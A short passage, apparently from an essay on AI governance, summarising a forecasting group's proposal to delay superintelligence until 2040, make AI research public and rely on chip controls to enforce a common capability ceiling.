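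*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes nearly the opposite of two tiers. Governments would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This would remove most of the grievance about haves and have-nots below the common ceiling. But public research would spread efficient training methods to everyone, so enforcing the ceiling would depend even more on controlling chips.
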